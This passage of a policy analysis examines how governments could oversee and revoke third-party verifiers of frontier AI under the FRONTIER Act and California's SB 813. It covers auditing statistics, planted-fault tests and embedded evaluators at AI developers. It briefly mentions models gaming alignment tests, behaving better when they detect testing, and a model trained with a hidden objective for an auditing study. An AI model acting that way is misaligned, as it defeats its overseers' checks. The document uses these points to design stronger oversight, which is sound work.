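The verifier is still more likely to be competent than careless, and a careless one has a 59% chance of going five years without an incident. A ground for withdrawal based only on results would therefore punish some competent verifiers and leave most careless ones in place for years.

A statute can base withdrawal on a verifier's conduct or on its results. Evidence of conduct is available in contracts, emails and test logs before any harm occurs, but a verifier can follow every procedure and still be useless. The statute therefore needs both grounds, though a bad result should normally open an investigation, and withdrawal should depend on the findings.

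Drafters also have to decide whether a ground obliges the supervisor to withdraw authority. A mandatory ground is useful against a supervisor that is friendly with the verifier. But if withdrawal is the only penalty, an official who thinks it excessive will avoid finding that the breach occurred. Mandatory grounds work best for serious breaches that take little judgement to establish, such as lying in an application or refusing to hand over records.

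### The six findings in the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Those rules must include at least six findings that oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

1. The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
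3. A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models it verified lack, or have lacked, adequate protection against catastrophic risk.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has breached its duties under the bill's section on verification.

An inaccurate plan is sufficient grounds for withdrawal, even if the verifier made an honest mistake. Departing from the plan is harder to prove, because a verifier that skipped a promised test can argue that skipping it made no real difference.

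The finding on independence requires a change, so it would not cover a verifier that disclosed close ties to a developer and received a licence anyway. The Under Secretary would need another ground to correct that mistake. The bill forbids developers to tie the pay of their annual compliance auditors to the results, but it leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to be set by regulation.

A verifier can lose its licence for obsolete methods without being at fault. That is a reasonable way to remove outdated verifiers, but a new kind of model could defeat every verifier's tests in the same month. Read literally, the bill would then require the Under Secretary to revoke every licence, leaving the largest developers with no licensed verifier to hire. Few officials would find the methods obsolete if that were the result. The regulations could avoid the problem by treating a method as obsolete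 only when a better one has been available for, say, six months.

The last finding is the most dangerous to an honest verifier because it covers any breach of duty, including a report filed a day late, while three of the others require something "material". A government that resented a verifier's conclusions could use a missed deadline to withdraw the verifier's authority.

All six are mandatory only once the Under Secretary has made the finding. The bill sets no deadline for making one and gives nobody a right to demand one, so a reluctant official can avoid acting by not investigating. The official may also lack the staff to investigate. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office exists through a single line in the bill's definitions. The bill lets the office charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers, so Congress would have to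 fund the supervision of verifiers separately.

### The exception for a verifier that gave a warning

A verifier can keep its licence after approving, or at least assessing, an inadequately protected model if it proves two things. It must show that it identified the weakness in a report and recommended corrective action that would have been adequate. It must also show that the failure happened because the developer did not take that action, and not because of any fault in its own work.

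The exception is fair in principle, because a verifier cannot force a developer to follow its advice. Putting the burden of proof on the verifier also makes sense for its own reports and tests, but less so for what the developer did afterwards. The developer holds most of that evidence and, if victims are suing it, has a strong incentive to say that the advice was bad.

The exception also rewards verifiers for flagging too much. If a report lists 200 weaknesses, one of them will probably bear on whatever later goes wrong. Verifiers must also recommend an adequate remedy for each weakness, which limits this tactic, and the regulations could limit it further by making them rank the weaknesses by seriousness.

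The finding is also ambiguous, because it applies to models "verified by" the verifier, but the bill defines only assessment, not verification. A verifier that had criticised a model could argue that it never verified the model and so never needed the exception.

### Who advises on revocation, and what the bill leaves out

The expert panels that advise on revocation would each cover one or more specific catastrophic risks, so biologists could judge a verifier's tests of whether a model helps with pathogens. The bill does not set the panels' size, their members' terms or conflict-of-interest rules, and it does not require the Under Secretary to publish their advice. A panel could give a cautious official the technical support needed to revoke a licence, or a reason to wait.

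Verifiers' licences do not expire under the July text, although large developers must renew their registrations every year. The Under Secretary could probably set an expiry date by regulation. The bill also makes no provision for interim suspension, hearings or appeals for verifiers, but it gives developers a hearing and court review when the government restricts their models.

A revised version appeared on 19 November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it adds a federal floor for AI legislation and a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Neither change concerns revocation directly, but the new category could widen the grounds for it. If the July findings remain, a verifier could lose its licence because a model it verified lacked adequate protection against that risk. A federal floor normally lets states set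 stricter rules, so a verifier might also lose its designation in California but keep its federal licence.

### Proof, suspension and the right to be heard

How sure a supervisor should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a good verifier and *D* the cost of leaving a bad one in place. If *p* is the probability that the verifier is bad, stopping it is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when:

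*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*)

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If leaving a bad verifier in place does four times as much harm as stopping a good one, the threshold falls to 20%. The 36% suspicion after a single incident would then justify stopping the verifier, although it would not meet the civil standard.

The main argument for interim suspension is that a mistaken suspension of sixty days usually does less harm than a mistaken withdrawal, so the supervisor can suspend on weaker evidence and demand proper proof before ending the designation. But a small verifier may lose its only two clients in those sixty days. A short time limit and a prompt hearing reduce this damage but do not eliminate it.

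American constitutional law allows roughly this arrangement. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for fifteen days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court held that the state could rely on the test to suspend him before a hearing, but had to guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, which New York's law did not do.

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, would fill some of the gaps in the FRONTIER Act. Before an agency starts proceedings to revoke a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. It can skip both if the conduct was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The verifier could challenge the revocation in court and ask the judge to pause it during the case.

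The chance to comply is much better suited to breaches a verifier can correct, by filing a missing report or selling an investment, than to a disaster, which it cannot undo. The bill helps by covering models that "have failed" as well as those that still fail, so repairing a model later would not obviously let the verifier keep its licence.

### A verified model that causes serious harm

Suppose a verifier reports in March that a developer's safeguards against hacking are adequate, and the developer releases the model in April. In September, criminals use the model to design an attack that destroys $2 billion of industrial equipment. The Under Secretary wants to revoke the verifier's licence.

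| Finding | Evidence needed | What could save the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading plan | The plan described tests or staff that the verifier did not have | The plan was accurate, but the tests were poor |
| Departure from the plan | Logs that lack a promised hacking test | The missing test would not have caught the weakness |
| Lost independence | A new contract or investment linking the verifier to the developer | The link already existed when the government issued the licence |
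| Inadequate protection | Proof that the model's catastrophic risk outweighed its anticipated benefits | Very large benefits, or an earlier warning from the verifier |
| Obsolete methods | Proof that newer models had outgrown the verifier's tests | Every other verifier used the same tests |
| Breach of duty | A late, false or missing report | Reports that were complete and on time, however poor the judgement in them |

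The harm alone would not prove the finding on inadequate protection, even though that finding seems to fit this case, because the bill weighs a model's catastrophic risk against its anticipated benefits. A model with $50 billion in anticipated benefits and a 10% chance of causing $2 billion in damage has an expected loss of $200 million, so it would pass easily even if the damage then occurred.

The result changes if the same weakness also created a 1% chance of an attack that killed a million people. At $10 million a life, which is close to the figures American agencies use, the expected loss from that attack is $100 billion, twice the benefits. The licence would therefore depend on the estimated probability of a much worse event that had not happened. Two experts could easily differ on that probability by a factor of ten, which would be enough to change the result.

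The Under Secretary would also have to show what the model contributed, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. The developer has the records of what the attackers asked and what the model answered, so it would control much of the evidence about whether the attack falls within the definition.

Suppose the March report had recommended an extra filter on hacking requests. If the developer never installed it, the verifier has a good case for the exception. If the developer installed it and the attackers got past it, the exception probably fails, because the recommendation was not adequate. The case is harder if the developer promised a weaker filter and the verifier signed an opinion that this would be enough. The verifier would then struggle to blame the developer, because it had in effect withdrawn its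 own warning.

Delay could protect the verifier even if the evidence against it is good. The Under Secretary might spend months establishing the cause, convening a panel, giving notice and considering the reply. If this took a year, the verifier would have to produce at least two more reports on the same developer in that time, and any other clients could keep relying on its work. The Under Secretary can at any time order another licensed verifier to repeat the assessment. That would be a sensible first step, but the first verifier would keep its licence meanwhile.

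The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. Because this attack destroyed only property, the owners could not sue the verifier even if it had lied. The bill's civil fines for breaches of the verification rules apply to developers, so losing the licence is the main penalty a verifier faces.

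### Steps short of withdrawal

An official whose only sanction is revocation will often do nothing. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the classic case for graduated sanctions, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and warnings and moves to harsher penalties if these fail. Firms cooperate with the mild steps because they believe that harsh ones will follow if they don't.

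The European Union's AI Act has a similar procedure for the private bodies that assess certain high-risk AI systems, though not frontier models. If such a body stops meeting the Act's requirements, the national authority must investigate, hear its side, and then restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

A similar scale for frontier verifiers could begin with a public order to correct the fault by a fixed date. The supervisor could then stop the verifier from taking new clients, then remove one area of its work, then suspend it, and finally withdraw its authority. Removing one area is especially useful because the supervisor has to replace only that part of the verifier's work. For example, a verifier that was poor at biology could lose that area and continue to test for hacking.

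The FRONTIER Act allows some of this, since the regulations must specify when a verifier has to take corrective action. But they cannot set a milder penalty once the Under Secretary has made one of the six findings. They could only define the findings narrowly, for instance by counting a late report as a breach of duty only if the verifier also misses a second deadline.

Graduated sanctions can give a supervisor an excuse never to withdraw a verifier's authority, because issuing another warning is less trouble. The statute can counter this with automatic steps, such as suspension if the verifier has not corrected a serious fault within ninety days. Deliberate deception should lead straight to withdrawal, because corrective training does not make a dishonest verifier trustworthy.

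### How California's law changed

The first version of SB 813, in 2025, had stronger incentives and a firmer end date. The state Attorney General would have designated private certifying bodies for three years at a time. A developer with a certified model would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to LegiPlex. This could have protected the developer when victims sued.

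Under California's SB 813, the Attorney General could have revoked a designation for a misleading plan, systematic departures from the plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, or significant harm from a certified model. The resemblance to the FRONTIER Act is not a coincidence. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has welcomed the federal bill as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. The main differences are that the Attorney General could have chosen whether to revoke, and that actual harm would have been a sufficient ground.

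By the summer of 2026, the bill instead gave the job to a new commission. According to the California State Assembly, that version had minimum standards for complying with state law, advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it, and procedures for suspending or terminating an auditor's registration. Legislators then removed the commission, and the Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none on 30 August.

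The law, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls a voluntary framework, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Government Operations Agency designates verifiers and has until 1 January 2028 to write procedures for suspending and terminating them. According to the text on GovBuddy, those procedures must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. They must also consider any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence.

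This was an improvement because the agency can suspend a verifier without ending its designation, and can act on sloppy records or weak security before anyone gets hurt. The broad competence ground could also cover a verifier that follows its own plan but does bad work. Removing the presumption of reasonable care stopped lenient verifiers from selling legal protection, though a court may still treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

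California dropped the three-year term, so a designation can now continue indefinitely unless the agency adds an expiry date or ends it. The supervisor is also no longer separate from the governor, who appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency, whereas voters elect the Attorney General. Withdrawal now matters less to developers too. Under the 2025 bill, a developer could have worried about losing its legal protection if its certifier got into trouble, but developers now have no such protection.

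A firm that loses its designation as a verifier could go on auditing AI companies, because SB 813 does not make the loss of a designation end an auditor's registration. Auditors are registered separately under AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as setting standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The agency could at least make each termination trigger a review of the firm's registration.

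The agency's criteria for designation are due by 1 May 2027, but the law allows eight more months for the suspension procedures. Unless the agency publishes both together, it could designate a verifier before it has a procedure for suspending one.

### Letting a designation expire

An expiry date ends a verifier's authority without the supervisor having to start a dispute. With three-year terms, a verifier that turns bad at a random point will have eighteen months left on average. Expiry is far too slow to replace suspension and withdrawal when developers release several models a year, but it limits how long an inattentive supervisor can leave a bad verifier in place.

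A verifier's licence would not necessarily end on its expiry date. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a federal licence for continuing work applies for renewal on time, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. A verifier could therefore keep operating if its supervisor never decided the application. If Congress wanted the licence to lapse on schedule, it would have to expressly exempt verifiers from that rule.

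The best evidence on expiry comes from American states, which began passing sunset laws in the 1970s. These laws end an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 1982 Common Cause, an advocacy group that had promoted the idea, looked at about 1,500 reviews and found that legislatures had ended nearly one in five of the bodies and changed nearly one in three. Texas still uses the system. In several hundred reviews since 1977, its legislature has abolished about forty agencies and merged around fifty into others.

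One in five is high compared with the rate of active withdrawal. The SEC, for example, has never ended the designation of FINRA or its predecessor, which dates from 1939. But the comparison makes sunset laws look more effective than they are, because many of the state bodies that ended were small or barely active. Reviews also take a lot of legislators' time. Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a third of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them.

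Expiry dates also invite bargaining over unrelated matters. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held up a bill that would have kept the state's medical board from expiring, which helped him force a special session on his other priorities. Two years later the legislature failed to agree on renewing the board that licenses plumbers. The governor kept it going by executive order, using emergency powers that dated from a hurricane in 2017. A President might not have the power to rescue a licensing body this way.

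Making every designation expire together can also cause a shortage of approved bodies. In 2017 new European rules required all the private bodies that certify medical devices to apply again. By the time the rules took full effect in 2021, only about twenty had qualified, down from more than fifty under the old system. The review probably removed some weak certifiers, but it also contributed to a shortage so severe that the EU extended manufacturers' deadlines in 2023.

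Staggered terms of two or three years seem worthwhile where verifiers compete. The supervisor would have to publish its decision on renewal, with reasons, at least ninety days before each designation expired, so that clients had time to move. If the supervisor missed the deadline, the designation would lapse. Where there is only one body, the same rule could end all oversight because the supervisor was short of staff, so the statute should allow one short extension and require the supervisor to explain publicly why it was needed.

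## Finding out whether the body is failing

A supervisor can use a statute's grounds for withdrawal only if it finds out that one of them applies, and it normally knows much less than the body it supervises. Suppose a verifier works inside a developer for four months and then sends its government supervisor a sixty-page report. The supervisor sees only the report, so it may not learn which tests the verifier's staff dropped when time ran short, which logs they never opened, or how hard they argued over a bad result.

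The verifier has a similar problem with the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, tries to address it. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the job of checking their claims.

Better access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned to game them. A careful verifier and a careless one could therefore both conclude that the same model looked safe, and the supervisor could not tell from their conclusions which one had been careful.

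### Patrols and alarms

Political scientists still use the names that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave in 1984 to the two basic ways of watching an agent. In a "police patrol", the principal inspects a sample of the agent's work whether or not anyone has complained. In a "fire alarm", the principal sets up procedures that let affected people complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which had been accused of neglecting its agencies, sensibly preferred fire alarms, because much of the time spent on patrols goes to decisions nobody minds, while complainants do much of the work of an alarm for free.

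A supervisor can rely on complaints when the people harmed by a mistake can tell that it has happened. In frontier AI, a developer that unfairly fails an assessment will complain right away, but one that passes too easily has no reason to, and the people put at risk may not know that the assessment took place. A supervisor that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about verifiers that are too strict, and may not learn that one is too lenient until a model causes a disaster.

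Rival developers could help, since they have the expertise to spot a weak assessment and a motive to report it. But they can't see each other's records, and a company that uses the same lenient verifier would rather keep quiet.

A patrol can catch a lenient verifier before anyone gets hurt, if the inspectors check the right things. Inspectors who check only that reports are on time, complete and signed will catch a disorganised verifier but miss one that runs weak tests and documents them well. Inspectors can also miss favouritism. If a verifier has five clients and is lenient only with the largest, an inspector who picks one client at random has a four-in-five chance of finding nothing wrong.

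### What the FRONTIER Act would tell the government

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives combines the two methods. These are the main ways in which information about verifiers and their clients would reach the government:

| Information | Who sends it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | Verifier | At least every six months | A poor assessment can still fill a complete report |
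| Developer's response | Developer | Within 30 days of receiving the assessment | The developer summarises the findings |
| Supplemental report | Verifier | Within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds | The verifier may never decide this |
| Referral of imminent danger | Verifier | Within 72 hours of identifying it | The verifier may not recognise it |
| Ordered assessment | Verifier | Whenever the Under Secretary asks | The Under Secretary may not ask |
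| Review of the verifier market | Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Every year | It covers the market, not individual assessments |

The verifier must send each assessment report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold a bad one. The report must describe any limits on the verifier's access, and the lead assessor must sign it. The developer then has fourteen days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. This exchange gives a supervisor a dated record of what the verifier asked for and what it accepted. The developer and the verifier must both keep the full report and supporting materials for five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request.

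The urgent reports depend much more on the verifier's own judgement. The seven-day and 72-hour deadlines both start when the verifier reaches a conclusion, so a verifier that never rechecks its earlier work cannot miss either one. The bill's exception for verifiers that gave a warning is some reason to speak up, but it does not cover faults in the verifier's own assessment, so verifiers that did poor work gain the least from admitting it.

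The Under Secretary's power to order an assessment at any time is the nearest thing to a patrol. The Under Secretary can use it to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, to see whether a developer made the corrections it promised, or to follow up an incident or a big change to a model. The order can go either to the developer, which must then obtain an assessment, or straight to a licensed verifier. To check a verifier's work, the Under Secretary should send the order straight to another verifier, because a developer choosing the second verifier has good reason to pick a friendly one.

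The bill's ways of reporting problems are weaker. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Members of the public can report such incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary has to review only the developers' reports. It's unclear whether an employee could use the confidential channel to report that her firm skipped half its tests, because that isn't a critical safety incident as the bill defines one.

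Outsiders would see each assessment without its trade secrets and security details, which they could not obtain under freedom-of-information law. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and referrals of imminent danger, and could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looks too broad. This gives some protection if the federal supervisor is reluctant to look for problems.

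The GAO, which works for Congress, would report on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry. That is a sensible check on the whole arrangement, including the official who runs it. But the GAO would probably have very little to review the first time, because its first report is due a year after the bill becomes law, and the largest developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one is licensed.

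### What a clean record proves

Suppose five developers are large enough to need a verifier and each receives two reports a year. After three years the supervisor has 30 reports. A report counts as a failure if it approves safeguards that a competent assessor would have rejected. Suppose the supervisor has seen no failures.

If each report independently has a probability *p* of being a failure, the chance of 30 good ones in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 9.5%, the highest failure rate that is reasonably plausible given the record. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound after *n* trials without a failure at roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%.

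The supervisor therefore cannot rule out that nearly one report in ten is bad. A system with a 5% failure rate would produce a perfect record like this more than a fifth of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean reports, or thirty years at ten a year.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because it assumes that the supervisor would notice every failure. If it would notice only one in five, the bound rises to almost 50%. The reports are also not independent. A verifier that overlooks a weakness in January will probably overlook it again in July with the same staff and tests. If the six reports on each developer are either all right or all wrong, the supervisor has five independent observations instead of thirty, and the bound is about 45% even if it would notice every failure. If one verifier assesses all five developers in the same way, the supervisor can learn almost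 nothing from the record.

None of this is evidence that the verifiers are bad, but three years without an incident is very little evidence that a delegated body is good, even if a minister cites it in the body's defence. A supervisor that wants to know sooner has to create its own evidence.

### Better tests of a verifier

The most direct method is to have someone else repeat a sample of assessments. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested something similar on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent teams sent by the researchers took the readings again and found that 59% did. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central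 fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the repeat measurements achieved alone. An inspector can also measure a chimney's emissions directly, while two AI verifiers may use the same flawed test and agree on the wrong answer. Repeating an assessment is good at exposing skipped work and conclusions biased toward the company being assessed, but much worse at exposing a mistake that the whole profession makes.

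Planting known faults avoids part of that problem, because the supervisor knows the right answer in advance. It could have a developer submit a copy of a model with a safeguard switched off or a harmful behaviour trained in, and see whether the verifier notices. Suppose a competent verifier finds 90% of such faults and a careless one finds half. If the supervisor plants ten and requires the verifier to find at least eight, the competent verifier passes about 93% of the time and the careless one about 5%, so the supervisor can learn more from ten planted faults than from thirty clean reports.

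Planting faults to test inspectors has worked in other fields. In 2015 undercover government testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners' record on hijackings had looked excellent for years. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on AI by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. A planted fault can therefore also show whether a verifier has enough access to do its job.

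It is hard to keep the test secret from the verifier. The supervisor needs the developer's help to plant a fault in its model, and the developer may want its verifier to pass. The supervisor could instead modify an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but a verifier would guess that an unfamiliar model was a test. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, so a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one.

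If verifiers are rotated, each will expect a competitor to read its files soon. American law requires accounting firms to change the lead partner on a public company's audit every five years, although the firm can stay. The FRONTIER Act's verification rules don't require either kind of rotation. A new verifier would need months to learn how a developer works, which is a real drawback when models change so quickly. If only two or three firms can do the work, they may also learn to go easy on each other, since each will inherit the others' clients. Rotating verifiers about every three years, with the supervisor occasionally assigning one, seems a reasonable compromise.

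Employees often know about a problem years before an inspector could find it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, contained strong protections for whistleblowers throughout the industry. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill that grew out of that draft, dropped them. It should have kept them, and they should cover verifiers' staff as well as developers'. In a field with so few employers, protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone to report a problem, so confidential reporting and some financial reward would help too.

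Published disagreements between experts are also useful, particularly when the experts agree on a conclusion but disagree about the evidence for it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report to go on. A supervisor that saw only the two conclusions would not have learned that METR found the evidence inadequate.

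The disagreement can also concern a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A verifier that records no such dispute with any client over several years deserves a closer look, because although its clients may be excellent, it is more likely that the verifier isn't challenging them enough.

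### Whether the supervisor has the staff

All of these checks require people who can judge a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act does little to supply them. Critics have noted that it creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line. The earlier discussion draft would have given the job to CAISI, authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and let the agency pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. The July bill provides no comparable funding or hiring power.

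The workload would be heavy from the start. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the office would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, decide which changes to a model count as substantial, and set up confidential reporting channels. After that it would receive at least ten assessment reports a year on five developers, with the developers' responses to each. Large developers would also normally send quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. An office with a handful of lawyers could log these documents without being able to judge whether they were correct.

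The criticism is fair, but the checks would not need an enormous staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. If repeating an assessment took the same effort, four full-time experts could repeat the assessments behind two of the ten reports each year. At the earlier benchmark of $1 million per engineer, they would cost the supervisor $4 million. A dozen experts could probably also plant faults and follow up complaints.

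Congress could pay for the dozen inspectors through the ordinary budget, even if the bill never mentions the money. Recruiting them would be harder. The supervisor would compete for staff with the developers and the verifiers it oversees, so its best inspectors would keep getting offers from the firms they inspect. The Federal Aviation Administration faced a version of this imbalance when it relied on Boeing's own engineers.

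The supervisor also has to be willing to look for failures. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and a Secretary who is worried about slowing down American developers could discourage awkward questions. A statute can reduce this risk by requiring the office to repeat a fixed share of assessments every year, chosen by lottery, and to publish the number of serious errors it finds. The GAO could then check a sample of the office's inspections.

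### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For now, outsiders get their deepest access to frontier developers through private agreements. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with this. A model can do serious damage while the company uses it internally, long before the public gets it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

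Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive material.

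This was a real change from the terms of an earlier review, which had let Anthropic block publication or cut any part of the review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it is little evidence of what the company would have done with a finding that threatened a major release.

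Redaction can still remove much of the important evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed, so a public supervisor would need the full version.

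OpenAI's terms for outside researchers are tighter. Sam Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four participants.

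Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions of its access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can work with a handful of models and a selection of internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides whether they may see anything more. Transluce says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is where some of the worst risks may first appear. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

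*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a different restriction on Apollo Research. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose client might buy it has a reason to stay on good terms, even if it never intends to sell.

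Still, OpenAI has loosened its terms. The contracts excerpted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and made their own terms confidential. A year later, evaluators can at least say publicly what they were unable to see.

The developers can also end these arrangements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges wrote this in September, before the new terms came out, and dismisses METR too quickly, given that it has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once,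 but is still right about revocation. OpenAI's pilots end on their own after a few weeks or months unless OpenAI agrees to more.

A supervisor may learn less from an evaluator whose access the developer can end. An evaluator that expects to need the developer's permission next year has a reason to be careful about what it reports this year, and the developer can quietly let an agreement lapse after a damaging report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused its verifier timely access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and it could not stop the government from reading the unredacted report.

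## What happened when other industries' delegated bodies failed

Governments have had to decide what to do about failing delegated bodies in aviation, higher education, medical devices, auditing and securities trading. In all five industries, someone in authority had the legal power to act. Only an accreditor of American colleges and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost their roles completely, and in both cases other organisations were already doing the same work.

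### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every new American airliner and then certifies each finished aircraft as safe to fly. For more than fifty years it has let private individuals and manufacturers' employees do part of this work. Under the system it adopted in 2005, the FAA authorises a company, which appoints, manages and pays the employees who act for the FAA.

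The FAA increased Boeing's share of the work of certifying the 737 MAX from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to supervise some 1,500 Boeing representatives.

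The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and they did not. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

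The FAA had received several general warnings. The inspector general reported in 2011 that some FAA offices were not dealing with company representatives who performed poorly, and in 2015 that the agency's checks often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety problems. In February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, unions representing FAA staff warned that trusting a company with so much money at stake to judge itself "contradicts human nature". In December 2015, Boeing had paid $12 million to settle enforcement cases and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. By June 2019 it had reportedly broken some of them, and the FAA had not asked for any of the extra money.

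On 26 November 2019, eight months after the second crash, the FAA stopped Boeing's employees from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production faults. But the certificate is the last check on a finished aircraft, and MCAS was part of the approved design, so a perfectly built MAX would have passed. Boeing kept its designation, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025. The FAA probably took back the inspection of finished aircraft because it could staff that work more easily than it could replace hundreds of design engineers.

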